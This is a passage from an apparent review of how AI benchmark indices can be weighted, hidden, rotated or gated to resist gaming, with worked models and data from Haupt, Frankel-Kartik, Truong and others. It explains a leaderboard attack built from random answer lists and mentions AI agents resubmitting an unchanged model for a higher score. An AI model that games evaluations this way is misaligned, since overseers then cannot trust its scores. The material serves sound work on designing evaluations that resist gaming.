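Effort appears only in the first two terms. The developer adds effort until the extra score, Aᵀv, equals the extra cost, Ca, which gives

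a = C⁻¹Aᵀv

Substituting this into the expected scores gives

Aa = AC⁻¹Aᵀv = Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ

The matrix *M* measures improvability. Each diagonal entry is the rise in an item's expected score when its own weight rises by 1. Each of the other entries is the rise in one item's expected score when another item's weight rises by 1. These effects occur because some work helps both items.

The evaluator wants the most social value after subtracting the developer's effort and risk:

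W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r vᵀΣv

At the maximum, a small change in any weight makes no difference, so Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0. Solving for the weights gives the rule:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

For independent items, the optimal weight on an item with improvability *x*, noise variance *s* and value *w* is *xw* / (*x* + *rs*). For example, suppose *r* = 1 and two items each have value 1. The first has improvability 4 and noise variance 1, so its weight is 4/5 = 0.8. The second has improvability 1 and noise variance 4, so its weight is 1/5 = 0.2.

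| Weights | Value of the expected scores | Effort cost | Risk cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the best equal weights) | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

An item can also earn weight without having any value of its own. Suppose that only the first of two items matters, so *w* = (1, 0), but work on either item helps the other:

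M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], Σ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], r = 1

Then Mw = (2, 1), and solving the equation gives weights of 5/8 and 1/8. The second item gives another noisy measurement of the same work, so the evaluator can reward that work at less risk to the developer. This raises the surplus only slightly, to 0.69 from 0.67 for the best index that uses the first item alone. If work on one item instead set the other back, so that the off-diagonal entries were −1, the second item would get a weight of −1/8, and a higher score on it would lower the index.

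The rule depends heavily on how much the developer dislikes risk. If *r* is 0 and *M* is invertible, the rule reduces to *v* = *w*, and the evaluator should weight each item by its value, however noisy or hard to improve it is. Noise doesn't matter in this case because, in this model, it never changes the developer's effort and is a burden only to a developer who dislikes risk.

Competition can reverse the rule. Haupt and colleagues also model two identical, risk-neutral developers who compete for a prize. The formula keeps its form, but *r* is replaced by a number that is negative when the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes is large compared with the noise. The formula then favours noisy items that are hard to improve, because the prize already causes too much effort and noise weakens the incentive. A leaderboard on which first place is worth far more than second may be closer to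 this case.

### The OLMES audit

Haupt and colleagues used a different source to estimate each of three quantities (value, improvability and noise) for the items in OLMES, a standard collection that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and other multiple-choice tests.

- **Value.** In a survey called WORKBank, 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model linked each test item to the five work activities it drew on most, such as analysing data.
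- **Improvability.** The EvoLM suite contains versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that differ in how much pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) or reinforcement learning (training by reward) they received. The researchers estimated how fast each item's score rose with each kind of training and converted the result into dollars.
- **Noise.** The PolyPythias suite repeats the same pretraining run with different random seeds. The researchers measured how much each item's score varied across eight seeds of a 410-million-parameter model.

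Few items tested work in which people clearly wanted AI. Only 6% of the weighted links between items and activities were to activities where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance. Between 27% and 29% were to valuable activities where workers wanted little or no AI involvement.

Mathematics items did particularly badly on this measure. In a set of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items lost to at least one general-knowledge item on worker preferences, so none was among the eight items on the Pareto frontier (those that lost to no other item).

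Some items were much cheaper to improve than others. For 50.3% of items, the cheapest method was supervised fine-tuning; for 35.4% it was reinforcement learning, and for 14.3% it was pretraining. The median cost per unit of improvement was $8,500 in the fine-tuning group, $104,000 in the reinforcement learning group and $250,000 in the pretraining group.

HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge had disproportionately many noisy items. After adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag had about three times as much noise as MMLU. One plausible reason is that HellaSwag's designers chose wrong answers that weak models were likely to pick, so a small change in training can change which answer a model picks.

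Haupt and colleagues suggest that equal weights would push developers towards items that fine-tuning can improve with little effort, and that weights designed with incentives in mind would reduce this distortion. But their formula gives *more* weight to items that take less effort to improve, if value and noise are the same. An evaluator who wanted to encourage pretraining would have to place a higher value on the items that pretraining improves.

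The improvability estimates are also rough. One item ranked 1,489th, with a 95% interval from 194th to 13,373rd. EvoLM's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, so for those methods, the estimated effort to improve a philosophy item is the effort to improve it through mathematics training. A developer who wanted a better philosophy score could probably get it with less effort.

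The models are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones, and Haupt and colleagues don't know whether noise would rise or fall with scale. Their measure of value leaves out consumers, students, scientists and safety. They didn't choose a value for *r* or calculate a final set of weights, so the audit can identify items that look weak but can't show how a complete index would change.

### Gaming and underweighting

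The model has a more basic limit, because it defines the benefit to society by the scores themselves. If a developer trains on leaked answers, the scores rise and the whole increase counts as a benefit. Leaked answers also make an item's score very easy to raise, so an evaluator who estimated improvability from such an item would give it more weight and increase the reward for cheating.

Other models separate improvement from manipulation. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement* (2024), an agent can improve its qualifications gradually through effort, or manipulate what the decision-maker sees without improving. The agent manipulates if it expects to gain more that way, given the chance of being caught and how much it discounts later rewards.

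Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study agents who can only manipulate. Suppose an evaluator estimates a model's true quality, *η*, from its score, *x*, and gives the score a weight *β*. Developers differ in their gaming ability, *γ*, and they game more when the score counts for more:

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate. Developers differ in their ability to game the score, so the evaluator can't tell whether a high score comes from a good model or from gaming. If they all had the same ability, the evaluator could subtract the same amount from every score.

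The evaluator's estimate is *βx* plus a constant. Suppose quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and *m* is 1. The mean squared error of the estimate is then

(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The first term is the cost of giving too little weight to real quality, and the second is the error from gaming.

| How the evaluator sets the weight | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
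| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses the relationship from before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Recalibrates until the weight fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Using the old relationship is no better than ignoring the score. Recalibration removes most of the error, but Frankel and Kartik show that an even lower weight does better. The recalibrated weight is the best fit to its own data, so a slightly lower weight fits almost as well and noticeably reduces gaming.

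The evaluator has to keep to the lower weight even when the data seem to support a higher one. Once developers respond to a weight of 0.59, a regression of quality on score gives a coefficient of about 0.74, so the weight appears too low. Raising it in response brings the gaming back. Competition makes it harder to keep the weight low. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that ignores useful information in credit scores loses out to its rivals. Similarly, customers who can see the separate test scores could calculate their own ranking with a higher weight, and if enough of them did, developers would respond to that ranking instead.

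Haupt and colleagues give more weight to a score that responds easily to effort, in a model where every gain is real, while Frankel and Kartik give it less, in a model where every gain is fake. An evaluator therefore needs to know what share of each gain is real. The simplest correction to Haupt and colleagues' model is to multiply each item's value by that share. In the earlier example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, if only a quarter of the gain on the first item is real, its weight falls to 0.2, the same as the second item's.

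### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a similar approach on people who had a financial reason to manipulate a score. Lenders in Kenya often set credit limits using data from applicants' phones, and borrowers have learned to change their behaviour to qualify for larger loans. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) describes an app that imitated these products. The app recorded the phone use of 1,557 people in Nairobi and paid them weekly rewards.

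The researchers first recorded normal behaviour. To measure how easily people could change it, they then paid randomly chosen participants for one behaviour at a time, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

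With these estimates, the researchers could predict how people would respond to any set of weights. If *x* is a person's natural behaviour, *C* the cost of changing it and *β* the weights, the predicted behaviour is

x + C⁻¹β

A standard method chooses the weights β that best predict a characteristic, such as income, from *x*. The manipulation-robust method chooses the weights that best predict it from *x* + C⁻¹β, the behaviour those weights will cause. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.63 cents for each call made. The robust rule reduced the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents but the addition for calls only to 0.54 cents, as calls were harder to manipulate. It also dropped incoming texts and added a small deduction for evening texts.

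In the final stage, the app offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings if it classified a participant as, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned the rule and whether participants could see it. The table gives the typical difference, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's true characteristics, across all the characteristics tested.

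| | Standard rule | Manipulation-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, before the rewards | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rewards, with the rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rewards, with the rule published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse than the standard rule on normal behaviour but 11% better when participants could see the rule (p = 0.021). For income alone, the improvement was 5% and not statistically significant. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it increased the error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule increased it by 9.3%.

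This is good evidence that an evaluator can measure manipulation costs in advance and use them to design a better published rule. The setting was easier than AI evaluation in some ways, since participants had a week to respond and small sums at stake. Phone use also predicted income and intelligence only weakly, explaining about 3% of the variation even before anyone manipulated it. The researchers' model was better at predicting which rule would do well than how badly a rule would fail. It greatly overestimated the damage to the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

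Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the usual alternative, retraining the rule after people have adapted to it. In an example with parameters chosen to make manipulation costly, the rule alternated between high and low weights on the easiest behaviour to manipulate and never settled. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for income and more for intelligence.

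### Metrics that developers choose to reveal

Developers often know more than evaluators about which metrics would be informative and how easily they could raise each one. Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, ask when an agent would volunteer a metric that the evaluator doesn't know exists. In their model, the evaluator pays an agent to do a task but doesn't know what the task will cost the agent. Before the evaluator sets the price, the agent can reveal a metric related to that cost. It can't lie about the metric's value or hide only the unflattering results.

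Suppose a task is worth 10 to the evaluator and is equally likely to cost the agent 1, 3, 7 or 8. The agent accepts if the price at least covers the cost, and the evaluator sets the most profitable price.

| What the metric reveals | Price offered | Agent's average gain | Evaluator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Whether the cost is 7 or 8 | 8 if so, otherwise 3 | 0.75 | 4.50 |
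| Whether the cost is 1 | 1 if so, otherwise 3 | 0 | 4.00 |

The agent gains by revealing which tasks are hard, because the evaluator then pays enough for them to go ahead, but loses by revealing which are easy, because the evaluator stops overpaying for them. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their example is a university that would tell a government funder how many low-income students it enrols, but not how much it expects from private donors. They also find that an agent may prefer to reveal a metric with noise added, which can leave both sides better off than concealing it would.

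By the same logic, an AI developer would readily publish a metric showing that its customers' tasks are unusually difficult. It would be less keen to reveal how closely its training data resemble a test, because a close resemblance would show that a high score took little effort. An evaluator who relies on developers for suggestions should therefore expect to hear less about easy gains, although it needs to know about them to set the weights. Real developers can also leave out individual bad results, which is not possible in the model.

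### Unknown costs and values

The main objection to this approach is that evaluators rarely know the costs and values that the formulas require. A developer's costs are usually confidential, and they change whenever someone finds a better training method. An evaluator who guesses them could choose weights that work worse than a plain average.

Rough estimates of cost may still be good enough. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, simulates an evaluator who believes that manipulation costs twice as much as it does and ignores how behaviours affect one another. The evaluator's squared error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 when the true costs were known and 3,961 under a standard regression. Two rounds of retraining reduced the evaluator's error to 2.5. The simulation deliberately used a case in which the standard method fails badly, so an improvement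 this large is not typical.

The researchers also tried replacing the cost experiment with a survey. They asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, how much Kenyans would change their phone use if paid to. The answers correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs. According to the study's 2026 online appendix, a rule based on the survey would still achieve about four fifths of the predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

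AI evaluators could measure the cost of gaming each test more directly by running a version of the Kenyan experiment on open models. They would train a model on material resembling one test at a time, and record the cost and the rise in both the test score and a separate trusted measure. Comparing the two rises would show roughly how much of the gain was real. A large developer's costs might differ from those of an evaluator working with smaller models, but the ranking of tests by how hard they are to game may carry over better than the exact figures.

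No such experiment can determine how much each item is worth to society, and the weights are often more sensitive to an item's worth than to how hard the item is to improve. In the example with independent items, doubling the first item's estimated improvability raises its weight from 0.8 to 0.89, while halving its value instead lowers the weight to 0.4. Haupt and colleagues can reply that a plain average also assumes values, since it treats a point on every item as equally important without justification. Their method makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it and recalculate the weights, but people who disagree about whether honesty matters more than coding will still want different indices.

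## Hiding, sampling and replacing the tests

An evaluator who sets weights by the effort they induce has to know developers' costs. In the third view, the evaluator avoids this by limiting what developers know. If a developer can't predict which tests will count, training broadly is safer than specialising in a few of them. The evaluator can hide the questions, draw the tests at random, or keep replacing them.

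### The evaluation game

Truong and colleagues analyse a game between one evaluator and one developer. A task is anything that gives a model a score, from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. Society needs models to do many tasks, some more often than others. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then builds a model, and the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the model's score.

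If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed list can guarantee the best model for society, because a task missing from the list might be the one that matters most.

Their alternative is to draw one task at random from the evaluator's private collection and publish the model's score on it. The developer then does best by maximising its average score over all the tasks it thinks the evaluator might draw, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. These can include tasks the evaluator doesn't have.

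Suppose honesty consists of four equally important tasks, and the evaluator can test only the first two. The developer has four units of effort to divide among the four tasks, and putting *e* units into a task produces a score of 50√*e* on it.

| What the developer expects | Score on tasks 1 and 2 | Score on tasks 3 and 4 | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tasks 1 and 2 can count | 71 | 0 | 35 |
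| 40% chance each for tasks 1 and 2, 10% each for tasks 3 and 4 | 69 | 17 | 43 |
| 25% chance for each task | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Between the first row and the last, the published score falls from 71 to 50 while the model's average honesty rises from 35 to 50.

The developer in the last row wrongly believes that the evaluator can test tasks 3 and 4, so the scheme is partly a bluff. It works best when the developer knows every task and believes that the evaluator does too. The first condition is fairly plausible for large developers, and Truong and colleagues point out that OpenAI has invested in benchmarks such as FrontierMath. The second is harder to rely on. Truong and colleagues count only about 20 benchmarks added in five years to HELM, a public evaluation project, and developers can see this too. No scheme can make developers work deliberately on tasks that neither side knows about.

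Truong and colleagues also put a limit on how much society can lose when the developer's expectations differ from society's needs:

loss ≤ 4*B* × distance

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the middle row of the table, the distance is 0.3, so with *B* = 100 the limit is 120 points, although the actual loss is 7. The formula gives a worst-case limit, which can be far above the loss in an ordinary case.

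The model has only one developer, who cares about the expected score, and the result may not hold when several developers compete for first place. Suppose nine rivals train broadly and score 50 on every task. A tenth developer who does the same has a one in ten chance of winning the tie. If it specialises in tasks 1 and 2 instead, and the evaluator draws one of the four tasks at random, it wins half the time. If the evaluator draws all four tasks, the specialist averages 35 and comes last, so drawing more tasks makes specialising less attractive.

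### How many tasks to draw

A score on one random task is also very noisy. If a model's scores vary across tasks with variance *σ*², and the evaluator draws *k* tasks from a collection of *n*, the average has a variance of

(*σ*² / *k*) × (*n* − *k*) / (*n* − 1)

When *k* is much smaller than *n*, this is roughly *σ*²/*k*. But each round of testing shows the developer which tasks the evaluator uses, and a larger *k* shows it more of them. If there are *N* tasks in total, Truong and colleagues' limit on the loss after *t* rounds is

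4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

With 1,000 tasks, 10 draws per round and 20 rounds, the limit is 4*B* × 200/1,200, or 0.67*B*. The table compares this with smaller and larger draws when scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks.

| Tasks per round | Standard deviation of the published score | Limit on the loss after 20 rounds | Last round with a limit below *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 0.08*B* | 333 |
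| 10 | 6.3 points | 0.67*B* | 33 |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 2*B* | 6 |

No developer's model can fall short of the best one by more than *B* on any task, so the average loss can't exceed *B* either. The formula exceeds *B* when 4*kt* is greater than *kt* + *N*, that is, when *kt* is greater than *N*/3, and above that point it is true but uninformative.

The factor of 4 is larger than it needs to be. The developer expects its model to be at least as good as the one society would prefer, so any loss comes from the difference between the two sets of probabilities. Each unit of that difference can add at most *B* to the loss, so the loss is at most 2*B* times the distance. In the example, the limit falls to 0.33*B* and remains informative for 100 rounds instead of 33, until *kt* reaches *N*.

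A more serious weakness is that the *N* in the denominator comes from giving the developer's initial expectations as much weight as *N* observed tasks. Under this weighting, seeing 200 tasks moves the developer's expectations only a sixth of the way towards what it has seen. If the initial expectations had the weight of only 100 tasks, the same 200 tasks would move them two thirds of the way, and even the tighter limit would be above *B*. A developer who suspects from the start that the evaluator's collection is narrow could learn to specialise within a few rounds.

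### Correcting the collection

Replacing old questions with new ones makes it hard to memorise answers. LiveBench, for instance, updates its tasks every month from recent sources. But developers can still learn what kinds of question to expect if those stay the same. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator also has to change the mix of tasks, by finding areas that the tests neglect and adding tasks there. The evaluator could find these gaps through users' reports of failures, or by systematically checking which languages or types of reasoning the tests cover.

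In their model, the evaluator shifts a share *ρ* of the mix towards a newly found gap in each round. What the developer has learned then goes out of date after about 1/*ρ* rounds. The limit on the loss, measured as a share of *B* and without the constant in front, levels off at *k* / (*k* + *ρN*) instead of growing. Truong and colleagues suggest choosing *k* to minimise the sum of this and the variance:

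*σ*²/*k* + *k* / (*k* + *ρN*)

The best choice is *k* = *σρN* / (√(*ρN*) − *σ*), provided that *ρN* is greater than *σ*².

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, there are 1,000 tasks, and *ρ* is 0.1. The formula then gives a draw of about two tasks per round. The published score would have a standard deviation of 14 points out of 100, which is too noisy for a good leaderboard. The number is so small because the formula adds a variance, in squared units, to a worst-case loss, and the model doesn't specify how to weigh the two. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of tasks should change than for setting it exactly. An evaluator who corrects the mix four times as fast can draw about twice as many tasks.

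Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on them. They then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that required no skills beyond four of the eight. The simulated developer divided a fixed budget among the skills.

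When the evaluator published its tasks, the resulting model stayed well short of the best possible one, no matter how many were published. With a random draw, the model improved as the developer knew about more skills and trained on more sample tasks, and it came close to the best possible when the developer knew all eight skills and had plenty of samples. In a version with 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the mix, and it grew faster when *k* was larger. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues consider the default for many benchmarks.

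Only the skills and questions in this simulation came from real data. The developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the results check the mathematics more than they predict what a company would do. Because the budget was fixed, the developer could improve one skill only by giving up some of another. Real models' abilities tend to improve together, so neglecting some tasks may harm society less than it did in the simulation.

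### Repeated scoring on one hidden set

A hidden test can leak even if nobody outside sees a question, because each published score contains a little information about the answers. Suppose a hidden set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 100 lists of random answers. Each list scores close to 50%, with some slightly above and some slightly below by luck. The developer reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each question across all 100 lists. The combined list will score about 60%. With 500 lists, it would score about 71%. On new questions, the same procedure would still be right half the time.

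*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a defence that uses an open dataset, which the analyst can see, and a hidden one. Each of the analyst's queries is run on both. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, the analyst receives only the open result and learns almost nothing about the hidden data. Otherwise, the analyst receives the hidden result with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns more about the hidden data only after overfitting the open data, and the method limits how often this can happen.

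Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for competition leaderboards in *The Ladder*. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a step, such as 5 points, and keeps a record of the best published score.
2. The evaluator scores each new submission on the hidden set.
3. If the score beats the record by more than the step, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step, publishes it and makes it the new record.
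4. Otherwise, the evaluator publishes the old record again.

Suppose the record is 50% when the attack with random lists begins. A random list's score has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a single list will almost never pass 55%, and the chance that at least one of 100 lists does is about 8%. The attacker therefore usually receives the same reply 100 times and can't tell which lists scored higher. The method would also have hindered the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment that resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score.

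For *m* submissions and *n* questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score is at most on the order of

(log(*mn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

The error hardly grows with the number of submissions, whereas under the attack it grows roughly with √(*m*/*n*). However, the limit on the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times for ordinary sampling error.

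The Ladder suits a competition in which only the best entry matters. A public index also has to score cheaper and weaker models, which would get no score of their own under the Ladder. Both methods protect a particular set of questions from overfitting, but neither stops a developer from improving only on the kinds of task the evaluator uses.

### Private tests in a public index

Artificial Analysis has moved much of its Intelligence Index onto private tests within a few months. In September 2026, it doubled their combined weight to 40% to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

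| Version | Released | Weight on tests with private questions or answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 20% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | 40% |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 45% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 60% |

The 45% comes from Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 4.3, and the 60% from IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report on version 5.

Some of these tests are better protected than others. AutomationBench-AA uses 657 tasks that developers haven't seen, but CritPt keeps only its solutions private, so a developer can read the problems and pay physicists to solve them. An evaluator who tests a proprietary model through its developer's servers has to send the questions there, and an unscrupulous developer could keep them.

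Artificial Analysis hides questions or answers from developers, but it publishes the name and weight of every test in the index. Developers therefore know which kinds of task count, so they don't face the uncertainty that Truong and colleagues' result depends on.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules. The previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained on similar puzzles without seeing the test. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over the earlier Opus 4.8. It did well on a game with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined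 rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on this kind of game, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell further behind the leader in version 5. According to IT之家, they trailed by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 26 in version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had promised to release the parameters but had not yet done so, was 12 points behind in version 5. IT之家 concludes that private questions had removed gains from training on public ones. That may be part of the explanation, but version 5 also introduced different and harder tasks and changed how they were weighted, so a real difference in ability on the new tasks could also have widened the gap.

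### Keeping a scale when tests change

Replacing tests makes new scores incomparable with old ones unless the evaluator links the two versions. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*, although the models had not got worse.

An evaluator can fix part of a rating scale with an anchor. AA-Briefcase rates models by comparing them with one another, so adding a model could change all the other ratings. Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000 and freezes each model's rating for the index when the model joins.

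A linked scale such as the Epoch index goes further by connecting old and new tests through models scored on both. Epoch AI's rough plan is to hold the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fixed as it adds benchmarks. Alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis released a separate Progress Index, which draws on Epoch AI's method and puts the main language models since November 2022 on one scale. Artificial Analysis can then change the Intelligence Index quickly to keep up with new models, while the Progress Index tracks change over time.

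Linking a replacement test to an old one can carry the effects of gaming into the new scores. Suppose several current models score 88% on the old test and 50% on its replacement. If both tests have a slope of 1, the sigmoid equation behind the Epoch index gives the replacement a difficulty 2 units higher. But if the models would have scored only 73% on the old test without training on its format, the true difference is 1 unit. Later models that take only the new test will then appear 1 unit too capable compared with models from before the gaming began, even if nobody games the new test. An evaluator can reduce this error by also giving the new test to older models whose scores are more trustworthy.

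Another drawback of replacing a test is that the new one has no history, so the evaluator can't yet know whether it tracks the construct as well as the old one did.

### Private tests and saturation

Keeping tests secret to prevent gaming may not keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues compared 52 public benchmarks with 8 private ones and found no meaningful difference in saturation, which is when a benchmark can no longer separate the top models. They also found no reliable effect of privacy in a joint analysis that included benchmark age, size and other properties. They advise benchmark designers not to rely on private test sets alone.

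That advice is sensible, but their evidence is too weak to justify saying that they reject the hypothesis. With only eight private benchmarks, the share that is saturated would have to differ between private and public benchmarks by about 37 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If privacy cut the share from 50% to 20%, a study of this size would miss the effect more than half the time.

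Saturation is also a poor measure of gaming. Suppose the five best models would each score 70% on a 900-question benchmark without gaming. Their scores are equal, so Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is 1. If two of the developers train on leaked answers and their models reach 90%, the index falls to about 0.02, and the benchmark looks much less saturated. If all five do it, the index returns to 1, as it would if all five models had honestly mastered the task. A private test set could therefore prevent much gaming without changing how often benchmarks saturate.

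Other results in the study give some reason to doubt that gaming is the main cause of saturation. Developers have most reason to target the benchmarks they report most often. Yet after adjustment for age, saturation had almost no correlation with how often a benchmark appeared in developers' technical reports (0.05), and only a weak, non-significant one with citations (0.22). Most of the benchmarks were already widely used, though, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but this could come from repeated optimisation or from better models. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism from their data.

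Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and rotating hidden subsets. A better way to test the effect of secrecy would be to give the same models public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty, then compare each developer's scores on the two sets.

### The loss of outside verification

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. When a test is public, anyone can check the answers and the grading, and mistakes are common enough for this to matter. In version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis corrected errors in the answer keys of one test and gave programs in another more time to run, because some correct but slow code had failed under the old limit. A developer whose model loses points because of a wrong answer key in a private test may have no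 way to find out.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the questions. FrontierCode, which carries 15% of the weight in version 5, comes from Cognition, a company that sells its own AI coding agent. In AA-Briefcase, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the work of competing models, some of them from those same companies. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges to reduce favouritism, but outsiders can't repeat the grading on the private tasks to check how well this works.

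Rotating the tasks is a partial remedy, since the evaluator can publish them once they no longer count towards scores. Outsiders can then find errors, although only after people have relied on the scores. Developers can study the retired tasks too, so the evaluator still has to change the mix of tasks to keep developers from specialising. Giving independent auditors confidential access would reveal less to developers, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

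*Leaderboard Incentives* analyses tune-before-test, an approach that doesn't depend on secrecy. The evaluator gives every model the same additional training before the test, as in Zhang and colleagues' train-before-test experiment. In the study's model of competing developers, this leads to a single equilibrium in which models rank in order of underlying quality. The evaluator would need permission to train each model, which companies that keep their models' parameters secret may be reluctant to give.

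## Keeping scores separate instead of adding them up

Even evaluators who hide and rotate their tests usually combine the results into one total, where a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another. According to the fourth view, evaluators should not allow this for some safety properties. A hospital should not accept a model that leaks patient records, however well it writes code. Compensation also makes a high total easier to reach, since developers can neglect whatever is hardest to improve and earn the points elsewhere.

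Universities have had similar trouble with the h-index, a single number based on how often other researchers cite someone's papers. Manheim (2023) points out in *Building less-flawed metrics* that datasets and software are cited less than their importance deserves, so researchers get too little reward for producing them.

### Means, minimums and gates

Suppose system X scores 95 on capability and 40 on safety, while system Y scores 65 on both. The table compares four ways of combining the scores. The gate in the last row gives a system its capability score if its safety score is at least 60, and zero otherwise.

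| Rule | X | Y | X's gain from one more capability point | X's gain from one more safety point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 67.5 | 65 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean, √(capability × safety) | 61.6 | 65 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 40 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate at 60 on safety | 0 | 65 | 0 | 0 until safety reaches 60 |

X leads only on the arithmetic mean. If a safety point takes X's developer three times as much effort as a capability point, the developer has no reason to work on safety under the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes a safety point worth 95/40, or about 2.4 times as much as a capability point, which still isn't enough. Only the minimum rewards working on safety over capability however much effort a safety point takes.

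Adding easy questions also affects the geometric mean. If the evaluator replaced 30% of the safety test with questions that every model passes, the safety scores would rise to 58 for X and 75.5 for Y. X would then lead 74.2 to 70.1, although neither system had changed.

A different problem with the minimum is that noise lowers it. Suppose a system's true score is 65 on each of ten metrics, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. Its lowest measured score will average about 59. Noise lowers the minimum much less for a system with one clear weakness, so the minimum penalizes balanced systems, and the penalty grows with each metric the evaluator adds.

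### Gaming at the threshold

When a system must score at least 60 on safety to pass a gate, the incentive to raise its score is concentrated just below 60. A developer whose system scores 57 has a strong incentive to gain three more points, whether by making the system safer or by gaming the test. A developer whose system scores 40 needs 20 more points and may give up. A developer whose system scores 85 can let safety fall to 60 if that frees resources for improving capability.

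Noise makes the threshold easier to game. If the test has a standard error of 4 points, a system whose true safety score is 57 has a 23% chance of scoring at least 60. With five independent attempts, it has a 72% chance of passing at least once.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* offers a partial answer. It proposes scoring a system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and approving it only if every score reaches a threshold. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must reach the threshold. With a 95% interval, the system in the example would need a measured score of about 68, and its chance of passing in five attempts would fall below 2%. However, a system whose true safety is 65 would fail about three quarters of the time. The evaluator could fix this by making the test about sixteen times as long, which would cut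 the standard error to 1 point.

The proposal doesn't require gates everywhere. A regulator could use a weighted sum for low-risk administrative systems, or rank national-security systems on control and auditability before considering anything else.

### Guardrails in AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a test from the software company Zapier in which AI agents carry out office work across simulated business applications. A program checks the final state of the applications, and an agent gets no credit for a partly finished task. The program also checks for things that should not have happened, because otherwise an agent told to email one person could pass by emailing the whole company.

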